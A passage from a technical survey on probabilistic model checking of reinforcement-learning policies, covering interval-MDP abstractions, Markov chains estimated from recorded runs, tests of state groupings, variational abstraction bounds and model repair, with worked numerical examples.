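The experiments used three tasks. In the first, a paddle must keep a ball bouncing, and the variables are the ball's height and speed. The second is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another and must decide when to accelerate. The third is a pendulum with three actions. Some runs saved time by *merging*, which means that when a new group lay entirely inside an earlier one, the program reused the earlier group. This table gives some of the results from Bacci's thesis:

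| Task and number of steps | Shape | φ | Merging | Bound on failure | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball, 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | yes | 0.63 | 30 min |
| Bouncing ball, 20 | rectangles | 0.1 | no | 0.006 | 91 min |
| Bouncing ball, 20 | octagons | 0.1 | yes | 0 | 33 min |
| Cruise control, 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | yes | 0.62 | 29 min |
| Cruise control, 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | no | 0.17 | 64 min |
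| Cruise control, 7 | octagons | 0.33 | no | 0.031 | 152 min |
| Pendulum, 6 | rectangles | 0.5 | no | 0.057 | 69 min |
| Pendulum, 7 | rectangles | 0.5 | no | none | over 3 hours |

The bounds for cruise control differ by a factor of 20, although only the grouping changed. Each is a valid upper bound, so the lowest, 0.031, is the one to use. An engineer who stopped after the first run, which gave 0.62, might have discarded an acceptable policy.

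Merging caused much of the looseness in the bounds. Bacci explains that a few large groups absorbed many smaller ones, and when one of the large groups touched a failure state, every group leading into it also received the high probability. The adjusted slopes that covered the car-following region with only 25 shapes made this worse. With merging and φ at 0.33, they gave a bound of 0.47, compared with 0.078 for ordinary octagons. Merging affected the pendulum less because its groups were small, but it had so many groups that the octagon version did not finish even six steps in three hours.

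### What a failed check means

A bound above the limit does not prove that the policy is unsafe. In the robot example, with a limit of 0.1, a start at 2 meters would fail the check even though its real failure probability is 0.05. One way to settle such a case is to take a suspicious starting state and compute its failure probability exactly, which is possible because a single start leads to finitely many runs. If the result is above the limit, the policy breaks the requirement, but if it is below, other states in the group could still be worse.

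The other way is to compute a lower bound as well. The model checker then uses the probabilities that make failure least likely and counts a group as a failure only if every state in it is a failure state. If a group's lower bound is above the limit, this proves that the policy is unsafe from every state in that group. If the limit lies between the two bounds, the engineer has to split the groups further.

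As with COOL-MC, an upper bound below the limit is only as reliable as the environment model. Both of Bacci and Parker's methods need the exact dynamics, in a form that can be calculated over ranges of values. Marzari and colleagues note that most verification methods also assume exact dynamics, while real systems face disturbances and change over time.

State-space explosion is a harder limit. With ten ranges per variable, two variables give 100 boxes, four give 10,000 and twelve give a trillion. MOSAIC reduces the number by building only the boxes that the policy can reach, but this kind of method is still far from handling a policy that takes camera images as input.

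The time limit is also hard to remove. For deterministic policies, Bacci's thesis describes a method that looks for a set of states the system never leaves, which gives a yes-or-no answer for unlimited time. This rarely works for stochastic policies, because they have some chance of taking every action in every state, including actions that lead out of the set.

### Newer methods

Part of the looseness comes from the interval MDP itself. Suppose a robot has a 0.3 chance of ending up in one of two unsafe groups, but the engineer cannot tell which. An interval MDP gives each group a range from 0 to 0.3, so it can assign 0.3 to both, for a total of 0.6. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, propose models that also include the total probability for such a cluster of groups. They prove that these give tighter guarantees than interval MDPs for the same division of the states.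 The models are meant for designing new controllers, so checking a trained network this way would still require bounds on what the network does in each group.

*Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the same problem as Bacci and Parker's second method but changes the training. In abstract training, the network receives the group a state belongs to instead of the exact state. Its action probabilities are the same throughout a group, so they don't need to be given as ranges. Abstract training does not help with a policy already trained in the usual way.

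The strongest bounds come from a method that does not use a model checker. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) trains a second network to give every state a danger value. This value must be at most 1 at the start and, to prove a success probability of 95%, at least 20 in every unsafe state. It must also fall on average at every step until the system reaches its goal. If the chance of ever reaching 20 were above 1 in 20, the average would have to rise above 1, which the last condition rules out. The bound therefore holds for any number of steps.

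A program checks these conditions on a grid of states and covers the states in between by using a limit on how steeply the danger value can change. For a success probability of 99.9999%, the value in unsafe states must be at least a million, so it rises steeply and the grid must be very fine. Badings and colleagues use the logarithm of the value, which only has to reach about 14. With this change and a better estimate of the steepness, they proved a success probability of 99.9999% on four two-variable tasks, including a pendulum, in about one to three minutes each. For one three-variable task, they proved the same probability in under eight minutes, and for another they proved 99.99% in about seven. On a four-variable task, they proved 99.99% within 90 minutes in five out of ten attempts.

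These results cover much longer runs than Bacci and Parker's, but the speeds are not directly comparable because the tasks and hardware differ, and Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for checking policies over many steps. Badings and colleagues also need to know the dynamics and the noise distribution. Their program adjusts the policy while it searches for a proof, so the guarantee applies to the adjusted policy, not the original.

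## Estimating a Markov chain from recorded runs

All the methods described so far need the environment's rules. Nobody can write down these rules for a robot that drives among people and furniture, but an engineer can let the robot drive and record what happens. The engineer then assigns each recorded state to one of a few abstract states, counts the moves between them, and uses the counts to estimate transition probabilities. A model checker can analyze the resulting Markov chain like any other.

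### Counting and dividing

Suppose an engineer records 1,000 runs of the four-state robot that pushes on half the time, without knowing any of its probabilities. The log might contain these moves:

| From | to free | to near obstacle | to goal | to collision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 308 | 464 | 768 | 0 | 1,540 |
| near obstacle | 232 | 116 | 174 | 58 | 580 |

Each transition's estimated probability is its count divided by the total for its row. The probability of moving from "near obstacle" to "collision" is therefore 58/580 = 0.1, and from "free" to "near obstacle" it is 464/1,540 = 0.301. These are *maximum-likelihood estimates*, meaning no other probabilities would make the recorded moves more likely. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) proves this for a chain built from a single run.

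The estimated chain gives a collision probability of 0.058 from "free", close to the true 0.0577. The engineer could have found 0.058 without a chain, because 58 of the 1,000 runs ended in a collision. The chain's collision probability always equals the fraction of runs that collided if every run starts in the same state and the log records each run to its end. The chain then visits each state as often per run, on average, as the robot did, so it also collides as often. This holds even if the abstract states are badly chosen.

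The chain is useful for other questions, such as the risk from "near obstacle" (0.154) or the risk after one of the probabilities changes. Those answers do depend on whether the situations grouped into each abstract state behave alike.

### A robot among obstacles

*Dependability Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning based Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies this approach to a wheeled robot that must reach a goal without hitting anything. Dong, Zhao and Huang trained the robot with DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an algorithm for actions that can take any value in a range. The network takes laser distance measurements as input and sets the robot's forward and turning speeds.

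The five abstract states depend only on the distance to the nearest obstacle. In the first state, the obstacle is more than 3 meters away and the risk is negligible. The next three states are levels of "benign failure", covering 2 to 3 meters, 1 to 2 meters, and less than 1 meter, and the closest level counts as critical. The fifth state is a crash, called a "catastrophic failure". Dong and colleagues counted the moves between these states and divided, as above, to estimate the transition probabilities.

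A second, two-state chain ends the mission at each step with probability 1/*L*, where *L* is the average number of steps in the recorded missions. This constant probability can distort the results. If a robot has a 1% chance of crashing at each step and every mission lasts exactly 100 steps, 37% of missions end without a crash. The combined chain, with *L* set to 100, gives 50%. With a 0.1% chance of crashing at each step, the difference is much smaller, at 90.5% and 90.9%.

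Dong and colleagues wanted to know more than the crash rate, so they defined five properties:

| Property | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Safety | Probability that the mission ends without a crash |
| Robustness | The same probability, among missions that reach the critical state |
| Resilience | 1 minus the average total deviation from negligible risk, as a share of the worst possible total |
| Detection | 1 minus the average number of steps before the critical state, as a share of the average mission length |
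| Recovery | Average number of steps from the critical state back to negligible risk |

Dong and colleagues did not compute recovery, because PRISM and Storm could not calculate an average number of steps for a condition with two stages. In the formulas for resilience and detection, any possible crash would make the average deviation infinite, because the paper defines the total for a run that never reaches its target as infinite. The reported scores are finite, so they presumably cover only the runs that reach the target. Dong and colleagues do say that resilience leaves out missions that crash.

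### What the scores showed

Dong and colleagues tested how the robot copes with poor sensor readings by adding random errors with a spread σ between 0.1 and 2.0. As the errors grew, safety and robustness fell, while detection and resilience rose. Dong and colleagues conclude that the properties conflict and that training may have to trade one off against another.

Much of this conflict comes from how the two scores are defined. Detection is higher when the robot reaches the critical state sooner, so a robot that heads straight for a wall scores well. As Dong and colleagues explain, resilience can rise because the worst missions now end in a crash and drop out of the average. Training a robot to raise these scores could therefore make it more dangerous.

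Dong and colleagues also tracked the scores over the first 300 training episodes. At first the robot moved cautiously and never reached its goal. Its safety score was still high because a mission that ends with the robot stuck counts as ending without a crash. After the robot first reached the goal, the scores fluctuated and then settled, but resilience and detection did not improve, probably because the reward did not include them. Dong and colleagues write in their summary that standard training "cannot improve dependability properties", which is too strong a claim for evidence from one algorithm and one maze.

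The training took place in simulation. Dong and colleagues also set up a physical robot, a Turtlebot3 Waffle Pi, in a laboratory with fixed and moving objects, but they give no separate scores for it. Their results therefore do not show whether a chain estimated in simulation predicts how often the real robot crashes.

### How many runs are enough

Dong and colleagues used 300 runs for each chain, after trying up to 500 and finding that the scores hardly changed beyond 300. They did not compute confidence intervals, and a stable score can still be wrong, because each new run changes an average less as the runs add up. Hoeffding's inequality, which PRISM uses to choose the number of runs, gives a simple proportion estimated from 300 runs a margin of error of ±0.078 at 95% confidence.

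For a margin of 0.01, this formula gives about 18,400 runs, but Budde and colleagues calculate that the Clopper–Pearson interval needs at most 9,701. They also warn against adding runs until the interval looks narrow enough, because its width depends on the same data as the estimate.

If none of 300 independent runs crashes, the 95% upper limit on the crash probability is still about 3/300, or 1%. But a chain estimated by counting transitions in those runs has no transition into the crash state, so the model checker returns a crash probability of exactly 0. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?*, saw this happen with a communication protocol that very rarely fails.

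### From counts to intervals

The remedy is to turn the chain into an interval MDP whose ranges now come from limited data. Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft describe the standard procedure in *What Are the Odds?* (2024). The engineer chooses an acceptable chance of error, say 0.05, and divides it equally among the unknown transitions. The robot's log has seven, so each interval may miss the true value with probability 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The chance that at least one of the seven intervals misses is then at most 0.05.

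The system moved from "near obstacle" to "collision" in 58 of 580 visits. Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of 0.03 to 0.17 for the probability of this move. The Clopper–Pearson interval is much narrower, from 0.07 to 0.14. When all seven transitions have Clopper–Pearson intervals, the interval MDP gives a probability between about 0.03 and 0.10 of reaching "collision" from "free".

Applying Clopper–Pearson directly to the 58 collisions in 1,000 runs gives a range of 0.04 to 0.07. The range from the Markov chain is about twice as wide, although both use the same data, because it allows for all seven estimates being wrong in the same direction at once. The limit of 0.05 lies inside both ranges, so neither method can determine whether the policy passes.

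Meggendorfer and colleagues found several ways to narrow the intervals around the chain's probabilities. A state with only one possible successor needs no estimate, and a state with two successors needs only one estimate, because the probabilities add up to 1. Some probabilities cannot affect the answer, so the engineer can leave them out and allow each remaining interval a larger chance of error. Together with better intervals, these changes cut the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100.

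Transitions that never occurred need a range too, unless the engineer knows they are impossible. The robot never moved from "free" straight to "collision" in 1,540 visits, but the probability of that move could still be nearly 0.004. Including it raises the upper limit on the collision probability by about 0.006. Including unobserved transitions can also make the calculation much slower. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) used the tool FACT, which computes such ranges by first deriving a formula for the whole chain. In one case, FACT took 6 seconds without the unobserved transitions and 141 seconds with them.

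*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proves that, with confidence 1 − α, a new run is safe with probability at least 1 − β. α is the chance that the recorded runs were misleading, and β is the upper bound on the probability of failure, computed from the interval MDP. The theorem applies only if the new runs come from the same environment as the recorded ones, so a chain estimated from runs recorded at σ = 0.1 would give no guarantee for Dong and colleagues' robot at σ = 1.

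Larger models need far more data. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool that designs policies from sampled transitions and builds abstract models with up to about 250,000 states. The probability of success it could guarantee rose substantially as the number of samples per abstract state-action pair increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

### When a chain is worth building

Statistical model checking avoids these intervals by estimating the property directly from whole runs. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes Gros and colleagues' version for trained policies, *deep statistical model checking*. A simulator runs a formal model of the environment, using the network to choose the action at each step. The method does not store visited states, so it can handle models too large for COOL-MC, such as the 12 × 12 avoidance game. It needs an executable model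 of the environment, but without one the engineer can apply the same statistics to runs of the real system.

To estimate only how often the policy fails from its usual starting point, direct estimation is the better choice because it does not depend on how the engineer groups the states and it gives a narrower range. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches on standard test systems and randomly generated chains, giving each the same time, from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. Direct estimation was significantly more accurate. The learned chains did well for systems with few states, such as eight, but could be far off for larger ones. The learning algorithms also had to work out which observations belonged to the same state, so the comparison may understate the accuracy of chains whose states an engineer has defined in advance.

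A chain can help when the engineer cannot restart the system. Wang and colleagues learned chains for three sensors from one long log of a water treatment plant, then tested them on another day's data. On average, the chains assigned a probability of at least 0.97 to the actual next reading. However, the readings change slowly, so the next one is usually easy to guess, and the high average is little evidence of how well the chains model rare faults.

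The chain can also be used to analyze periods longer than any recorded run. Ten-minute recordings contain no eight-hour runs to count, but the model checker can compute the risk over eight hours from the estimated transitions. This calculation assumes that the robot behaves the same way in the eighth hour as in the first ten minutes.

If an engineer can start runs in risky states, they can estimate the probability of rare failures more accurately. Suppose a robot comes near an obstacle in one run out of 1,000 and then collides one time in ten. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the engineer would expect about ten approaches to an obstacle but only one collision, which is too few for a good estimate. Another 1,000 runs started near an obstacle would contain about 100 collisions. The engineer can then multiply the probability of an approach, estimated from the ordinary runs, by the probability of a collision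 after an approach, estimated from the extra runs. This gives a better estimate than the single collision does. But the extra runs must start with the speeds and angles at which the robot arrives in ordinary runs, or the second probability will be wrong.

The same counting works for any system whose steps can be sorted into states, and *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies it to logs of language-model agents.

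A chain is useful for repair because the engineer can change one probability and recompute the risk. The collision count alone, 58 in 1,000 runs, does not show what to change. In the estimated chain, halving the probability of a collision from "near obstacle", and adding the difference to the probability of reaching the goal, lowers the overall risk from 0.058 to 0.029. To find out whether a different policy could achieve this, the engineer must also record which action the robot took each time and separately count the results of pushing on and of backing off.

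## Testing whether the abstraction can be trusted

The answers from an estimated chain depend on how well the engineer grouped the states, except for the share of recorded runs that ended in failure. The engineer therefore has to test the grouping before using the chain to analyse a time limit, a different starting point or a repaired policy.

### How a chain can mislead

Suppose a vehicle always crashes exactly three steps after its brakes fail. It passes through three states on the way, and the engineer merges them into one state called "brakes failed". In the log, one in three moves from this state leads to a crash, so the estimated chain moves from it to a crash with probability 1/3 at every step. The chain gives a probability of 1 − (2/3)³ = 0.70 for a crash within three steps, although the crash is certain by then. It also gives 0.33 for a crash within one step, although a crash that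 soon is impossible. The average time to a crash is three steps in both the chain and reality, so comparing average times would not expose the error.

An abstraction can easily merge states with different futures by accident. Dong and colleagues grouped states by distance alone, so a robot 1.5 meters from a wall is in the same abstract state whether it is driving toward the wall or away from it. They report no test of the grouping, and adding runs only makes the estimate of the same chain more precise, even if that chain is wrong.

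Small errors in the transition probabilities can also add up. Suppose that at every step, the chain's probability for any set of next states is off by at most 0.001. The chain and the real system can then be simulated side by side so that they make the same move with probability at least 0.999. They follow the same path for 200 steps with probability at least 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.82, so the probability of any event over those steps can differ by at most 0.18. The worst case occurs when all the errors are in the same direction. If the real system has a 0.001 chance of crashing at each step and the chain has none, the chain's crash probability over 200 steps is 0, while the real system's is 0.18. Over 1,000 steps, the real system's crash probability rises to 0.63.

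Changing the policy can make an accurate chain inaccurate. In the four-state robot, pushing on near an obstacle leads to a collision with probability 0.2. Suppose this is an average over wide gaps beside the obstacle, which occur three-quarters of the time and have a collision probability of 0.05, and narrow gaps, which have a collision probability of 0.65. An engineer retrains the robot to push on with probability 0.4 instead of 0.5. According to the old chain, this lowers the risk from "free" to 0.048, within the limit of 0.05. But the retrained robot also drives closer to the walls, where half the gaps are narrow, so pushing on now leads to a collision with probability 0.35. If nothing else has changed, the true risk is 0.085, which is higher than the 0.058 before the repair.

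### When merging is exact

Merging states loses nothing if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each group. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces this condition, *lumpability*, to work by Kemeny and Snell in 1960. The three brake states violate it, because the last one leads to the crash with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. "Obstacle on the left" and "obstacle on the right" satisfy it if each outcome (getting free, reaching the goal, colliding or staying near an obstacle) has the same probability from both states. States in a group must also have the same labels, so a collision state can't be grouped with a safe one.

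The corresponding condition for an MDP is *probabilistic bisimulation*. Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and every action gives them the same total probability of moving to each group. For questions about rewards, the rewards must match too.

Bisimulation is stricter than lumpability, and the difference matters because repair changes the policy. Suppose backing off has the same result at wide and narrow gaps, but pushing on has different results. The two gaps are then not bisimilar. Merging them is exact under a policy that always backs off, but not once a new policy pushes on. If the states in each group are bisimilar, the grouping stays exact under any new policy that acts the same way throughout each group.

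### When merging is only approximate

Speeds and angles vary continuously, so real states rarely match exactly. For a known chain that is too large to analyze, there are ways to measure how far a grouping is from exact. *The Arnoldi Aggregation for Approximate Transient Distributions of Markov Chains* (2025) uses a matrix *P* for the large chain, a matrix Π for the small one, and a matrix *A* that spreads each group's probability over its members. The small chain follows the large one exactly if both start from the same distribution and

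Π*A* = *AP*

The left side takes a step in the small chain and then spreads the result over the members. The right side spreads first and then takes a real step. In the brake example, suppose *A* spreads the probability evenly over the three states. A real step then moves one third to the second state, one third to the third state and one third to the crash, leaving the first state empty because nothing leads back to it. The small chain also sends one third to the crash, but it spreads the remaining two thirds evenly, 2/9 to each state. The absolute differences between the two results add up to 4/9.

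Each step adds at most the largest such sum to the error, and a real step never enlarges an existing error. After *k* steps, the error is therefore at most *k* times that sum, plus any initial error. *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* (2024) analyzes bounds of this type. Many forms of lumpability make the bound zero, but it can also be zero without them.

Another option is to guarantee only a lower bound on a controller's real success probability. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) builds an abstract model from data and gives it sets of possible transition probabilities instead of single values. The success probability computed from this model is such a bound if the sets cover the behavior of every real state in a group. The main difficulty is showing that the sets are wide enough.

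### Learning the groups from data

*Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) uses a neural network to group states, then measures the error this causes. The method, called the variational MDP, requires running the environment but not knowing its rules. It starts from a trained policy and records its steps. An *encoder* φ learns to turn each real state into a string of bits, called a *latent state*, from which a second network can roughly reconstruct the original. The method also learns a *latent MDP*, which gives the transition probabilities between latent states, and a *distilled* policy, a simplified copy of the original that takes only the latent state as input. With 9 to 16 bits, there are 512 to 65,536 latent states, few enough for a model checker. Some of the bits hold the labels, so safe and unsafe states never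 share a group.

The main measure of quality is the *transition loss*:

*L* = average over (*s*, *a*) of *d*( φ*P*(· | *s*, *a*), *P̄*(· | φ(*s*), *a*) )

Here φ*P* gives the probabilities of the next latent state in the real environment, and *P̄* gives the latent MDP's prediction. The distance *d* is the largest difference between the two in the probability of any set of latent states. The loss averages this distance over the states and actions that occur when the distilled policy runs in the real environment. Delgrange and colleagues call the loss *local* because it excludes states the policy never visits. A similar loss compares the rewards.

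The loss limits the error in a *discounted* probability, in which an event after *t* steps counts as γᵗ instead of 1, for some γ below 1. Let *V*(*s*) be the discounted probability of failure from the real state *s*, and *V̄*(φ(*s*)) the latent MDP's value. Then

average of |*V*(*s*) − *V̄*(φ(*s*))| ≤ γ*L* / (1 − γ)

To see why, call the average gap *G*. One step contributes at most γ*L* to *G*, and the rest is γ times the average gap at the next state. In the long run, the next state has the same distribution as the current one, so its average gap is also *G*. This gives *G* ≤ γ*L* + γ*G*, which rearranges to the bound.

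To estimate the loss, Delgrange and colleagues run the distilled policy and look up the probability that the latent MDP assigns to each observed next latent state. They subtract each probability from 1 and average the results. By their formula, an error of at most 0.01 with probability 99.5% requires about 33,400 steps. The formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes independent samples. Consecutive steps of one run are not independent, so taking steps from separate runs is safer.

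This estimate never understates the loss on average, but it can greatly overstate it when the environment is random. A perfect model of the four-state robot has a loss of 0. But the robot moves from "free" with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the estimate there, the average of 1 minus the probability of the observed move, is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62.

### What the learned models achieved

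In the 2021 experiments on five standard control tasks, the distilled policies eventually performed about as well as the originals. Most of the estimated losses were between 0.2 and 0.6. Training was delicate because the encoder tended to map every state to the same latent state. Training also minimized a quantity related to the loss in the bound, rather than that loss itself.

*Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2023) changed the training goal to include the loss itself, which made distillation up to ten times faster. It also corrected an error in how the model predicted bits. Suppose the next state is "goal" half the time and "unsafe" half the time, but never both. A model that predicts the two bits independently assigns probability 1/4 to a state that is both. The new version predicts the bits one after another, so each can depend on the earlier ones.

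The table gives their results for γ = 0.99. The fourth column gives the bound above, γ*L*/(1 − γ), which is 99 times the loss. Failure means an unsafe position or angle for CartPole and LunarLander, missing the goal for MountainCar and Acrobot, and not settling in a safe region for Pendulum.

| Task | Latent states | Estimated loss | Bound on the average gap | Computed failure probability (discounted) |
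|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so a bound of 13 or more gives no information. The loss would have to be about 0.0001 to guarantee an average gap of at most 0.01. Delgrange and colleagues expect the true loss to be lower than the estimate in practice. But the true loss equals the estimate where the state and action fully determine the next state, as in the standard versions of most of these tasks. The high losses in those tasks come from the merging, because states in the same group move on to different groups.

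The models may still be much better than the bound implies, because the bound treats every move to a wrong group as a switch between certain safety and certain failure, when a wrong group is often nearly as safe as the right one. Delgrange and colleagues also compared the average discounted reward in the real environment with the latent MDP's prediction, and the two differed by 0.04 to 4.3. With rewards scaled to lie between −1/2 and 1/2, as their theory assumes, the difference could have been as large as 100. The small differences are encouraging, but they concern rewards, and the results include no observed failure rates to compare with the computed ones.

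Discounting also lowers the computed failure probabilities. At γ = 0.99, a failure after 100 steps counts as 0.37 and one after 200 steps as 0.13, so the undiscounted probability could be several times higher. All these figures apply to the distilled policy, so an engineer who wants to rely on them has to deploy that policy instead of the original.

In *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on the latent states from the start, so no copy was needed. They also proved a bound on the gap at the start of a run, which the average over visited states does not provide. This bound is the loss times the average episode length, divided by 1 − γ. With episodes of 100 steps and γ = 0.99, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 would require a loss of at most 0.000001. If the question concerns only a single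 episode, errors can build up only within that episode, and the reasoning above gives a smaller bound, the loss times the average length. Guaranteeing the same gap would then require a loss of at most 0.0001, which is still small.

They applied the method to an agent that crosses a grid with moving obstacles. They divided the grid into rooms, trained a latent policy and model for each task in a room, and computed a plan for moving between rooms. The observed success probabilities were close to the predicted ones. A direct comparison like this is currently more useful to an engineer than the bound.

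### Comparing predictions with new runs

The engineer can make the same comparison for any estimated chain by setting some runs aside before building it. These *held-out* runs should test quantities that the counts don't already determine, such as the probability of a collision within a few steps, the time to reach the goal, or the risk after the robot comes near an obstacle. For the four-state robot, the chain predicts a collision within four steps in 4.9% of runs. In 400 held-out runs, that is about 20 collisions, and random variation would usually leave the number between 11 and 28. If 40 runs end in a collision within four steps, something is wrong with the chain. In the brake example, the comparison would fail after one step, because the chain predicts some crashes by then and the held-out runs would have none.

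A test for *dependence on history* can show where the problem is. If the chain is right, how the system reached a state does not affect its next move. The log of 1,000 runs contains 580 visits to "near obstacle", with 58 collisions. In 464 of these visits the robot had just arrived from "free", and in the other 116 it was already near the obstacle one step earlier. If the state is sound, about 10% of the visits in each group should lead to a collision. Suppose instead that 29 of the 464 new arrivals collide (6%) and 29 of the other 116 do (25%). This difference is about six times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

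The remedy is to split the state into "just arrived" and "still there". The overall collision probability stays at 0.058, but the probability of a collision within two steps of "free" falls from 0.030 to 0.019. The split also shows that lingering near the obstacle is the more dangerous behavior.

One split may not be enough. In the brake example, the test shows that a crash never follows a new arrival in "brakes failed" but follows half of the other visits. After the split, the chain gives a probability of 0.75 for a crash within three steps, up from 0.70. A second test and split separate all three states and give the correct probability of 1. Each split also leaves fewer visits per state, which makes every estimate more uncertain. If an engineer runs 100 tests at the 5% level, about five will fail by chance, so each test needs a stricter threshold.

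An engineer may not think to test every way that history can matter. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) measures how much information the whole history adds about the next latent state and the reward, beyond what the current latent state provides. If the history adds none, the grouping is a bisimulation. The method trains an encoder to reduce this quantity. The theory assumes that the networks can represent the true probabilities, so a low measured value could instead mean that they missed a pattern.

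### Collecting new data after a repair

A chain can pass all these tests and still fail for a repaired policy. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example in which the old policy almost never takes the action that leads to one region. The learned model assigns a reward of 20 to a state there, though the true reward is negative. The error hardly affects the average loss because the data contain so few visits to the region, but a policy optimized in the model goes straight to it.

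In their other example, the model merges a common state with a rare one that has a probability of 0.1. One action gains 2 in the common state and loses 20 in the rare one. If the old policy tries this action once in 1,000 times, only one run in 10,000 includes the loss. Early data can therefore make the action look good, although always choosing it gives an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2.

Delgrange and colleagues prove that data from the old policy can still bound the model's error for a new one if no action's probability rises by a factor of 1/γ or more. At γ = 0.99, the limit is an increase of about 1%, so a probability of 0.5 could rise to 0.505 at most. Changing the robot's probability of pushing on from 0.5 to 0.4 raises its probability of backing off from 0.5 to 0.6, a factor of 1.2. The theorem covers this change only if γ is below 0.83, which corresponds to looking about six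 steps ahead.

Most useful repairs are larger than that, so the engineer should run the repaired policy, build a new chain from its runs and repeat the tests. This is especially important after choosing the repair with the lowest predicted risk from many candidates. Its predicted risk may be low because of an error in the old chain, much as the optimal sepsis policy may have scored well because the data were sparse. The engineer must not use the new runs to choose the repair, or they will have the same bias.

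The environment can also change while the policy stays the same. Delgrange (2026) argues in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that current estimates of abstraction error are too conservative and often assume fixed data. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot discovers a rarely used shortcut. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but it has no data on the forklifts there. Delgrange proposes updating the error estimates continuously and treating poorly explored routes as uncertified. The paper is a research agenda, with no experiments so far.

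### From the simulator to the real world

If all the runs come from a simulator, even a chain that passes every test describes only the simulator. The experiments by Delgrange and colleagues all use simulated tasks, so they don't test whether the chain also describes the real system, and neither do those of Dong and colleagues.

An engineer can test a chain built in simulation by using physical runs as held-out data. Collisions may be too rare or too costly to count, but common moves are easier to compare. Suppose the simulated robot moves from "free" to "near obstacle" with probability 0.30, and the physical robot does so in 540 of 1,500 moves from "free", or 36%. The difference is about five times its standard error. If the chain is updated to 0.36 and the extra 0.06 is taken from the probability of moving to the goal, the collision probability rises from 0.058 to 0.073.

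This correction still takes the probability of a collision near an obstacle from the simulator. To check that probability, the engineer has to start physical runs near obstacles, at typical speeds and angles. The obstacles could be soft so that collisions are harmless. The result may not carry over to obstacles that move or that the sensors detect less well.

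## Finding the decisions at fault and changing their probabilities

The four-state robot pushes on half the time when it is near an obstacle. It collides in 5.8% of runs, which is above its 5% limit. To calculate the 5.8%, the model checker also computes the risk from every other state, and an engineer can use those values to find the decisions that cause most of the danger. *Model repair* then replaces some of the chain's probabilities with variables and searches for the smallest change that meets the limit.

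### Where the risk comes from

The robot's risk of ever colliding is 0.058 from "free" and 0.154 from "near obstacle". To compare the two actions near the obstacle, the engineer averages the risks of the states each can lead to, weighted by probability. Pushing on has a risk of 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.154 = 0.231. Backing off has a risk of 0.8 × 0.058 + 0.2 × 0.154 = 0.077. The robot would therefore be safer if it backed off more often.

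A chain with thousands of states has many such gaps between actions, and some matter more than others. For a small change, the drop in overall risk is roughly the gap, times the probability moved from one action to the other, times the average number of visits to the state per run. The robot comes near the obstacle 0.58 times per run on average, so moving 0.01 of probability from pushing on to backing off lowers the overall risk by about 0.58 × 0.01 × 0.154 = 0.0009. With the same gap, the same change would hardly affect the overall risk in a state that the robot enters once in a thousand runs.

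The risk in a state can be high because of an earlier decision rather than the one made there. Once a car is skidding, every action may lead to a crash with probability 0.9, and the mistake was to enter the icy bend too fast. A *fault* is a decision that can lead from a state where safety is still attainable to one where it is not. To find faults, the engineer computes the lowest risk any policy could achieve from each state. For the robot, this is 0 near the obstacle and 1 after a collision, so pushing on is a fault.

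The engineer can also look at the unsafe runs. One bad run is enough to show that an ordinary program breaks a rule, but a *counterexample* to a probability limit has to be a set of unsafe runs whose total probability exceeds the limit. For the robot, the direct route into the obstacle has probability 0.03, and two runs with one delay have probability 0.006 each. The total exceeds 0.05 only when the set includes the nine most likely unsafe runs. In a larger chain, the set may contain thousands of runs that differ only in how often the robot goes around the same loop.

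A *critical subsystem* avoids this repetition by listing states instead of runs. It is a set of states for which the unsafe runs that stay inside the set until they fail have a total probability above the limit. For the robot, these states are "free" and "near obstacle". These two states would still be enough to explain the violation if the robot had to cross a thousand more rooms on its way to the goal.

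Češka, Dehnert and colleagues (2019), in *Model Repair Revamped*, use such subsystems to speed up the search for a repair. Any candidate that leaves the critical subsystem unchanged must fail, because the runs inside it still break the limit. One counterexample can therefore rule out many candidates. However, Chen, Hahn and colleagues (2013), in *Model Repair for Markov Decision Processes*, had earlier noted that counterexamples are often complicated and take a lot of computation, and that few people had used them.

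### Turning probabilities into variables

Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues (2011), in *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems*, gave the repair problem its standard form. The engineer chooses which states are controllable and adds a variable amount to some of their transition probabilities. The amounts in each row must cancel out, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The repair is the set of values that meets the PCTL property at the lowest cost, where a typical cost is

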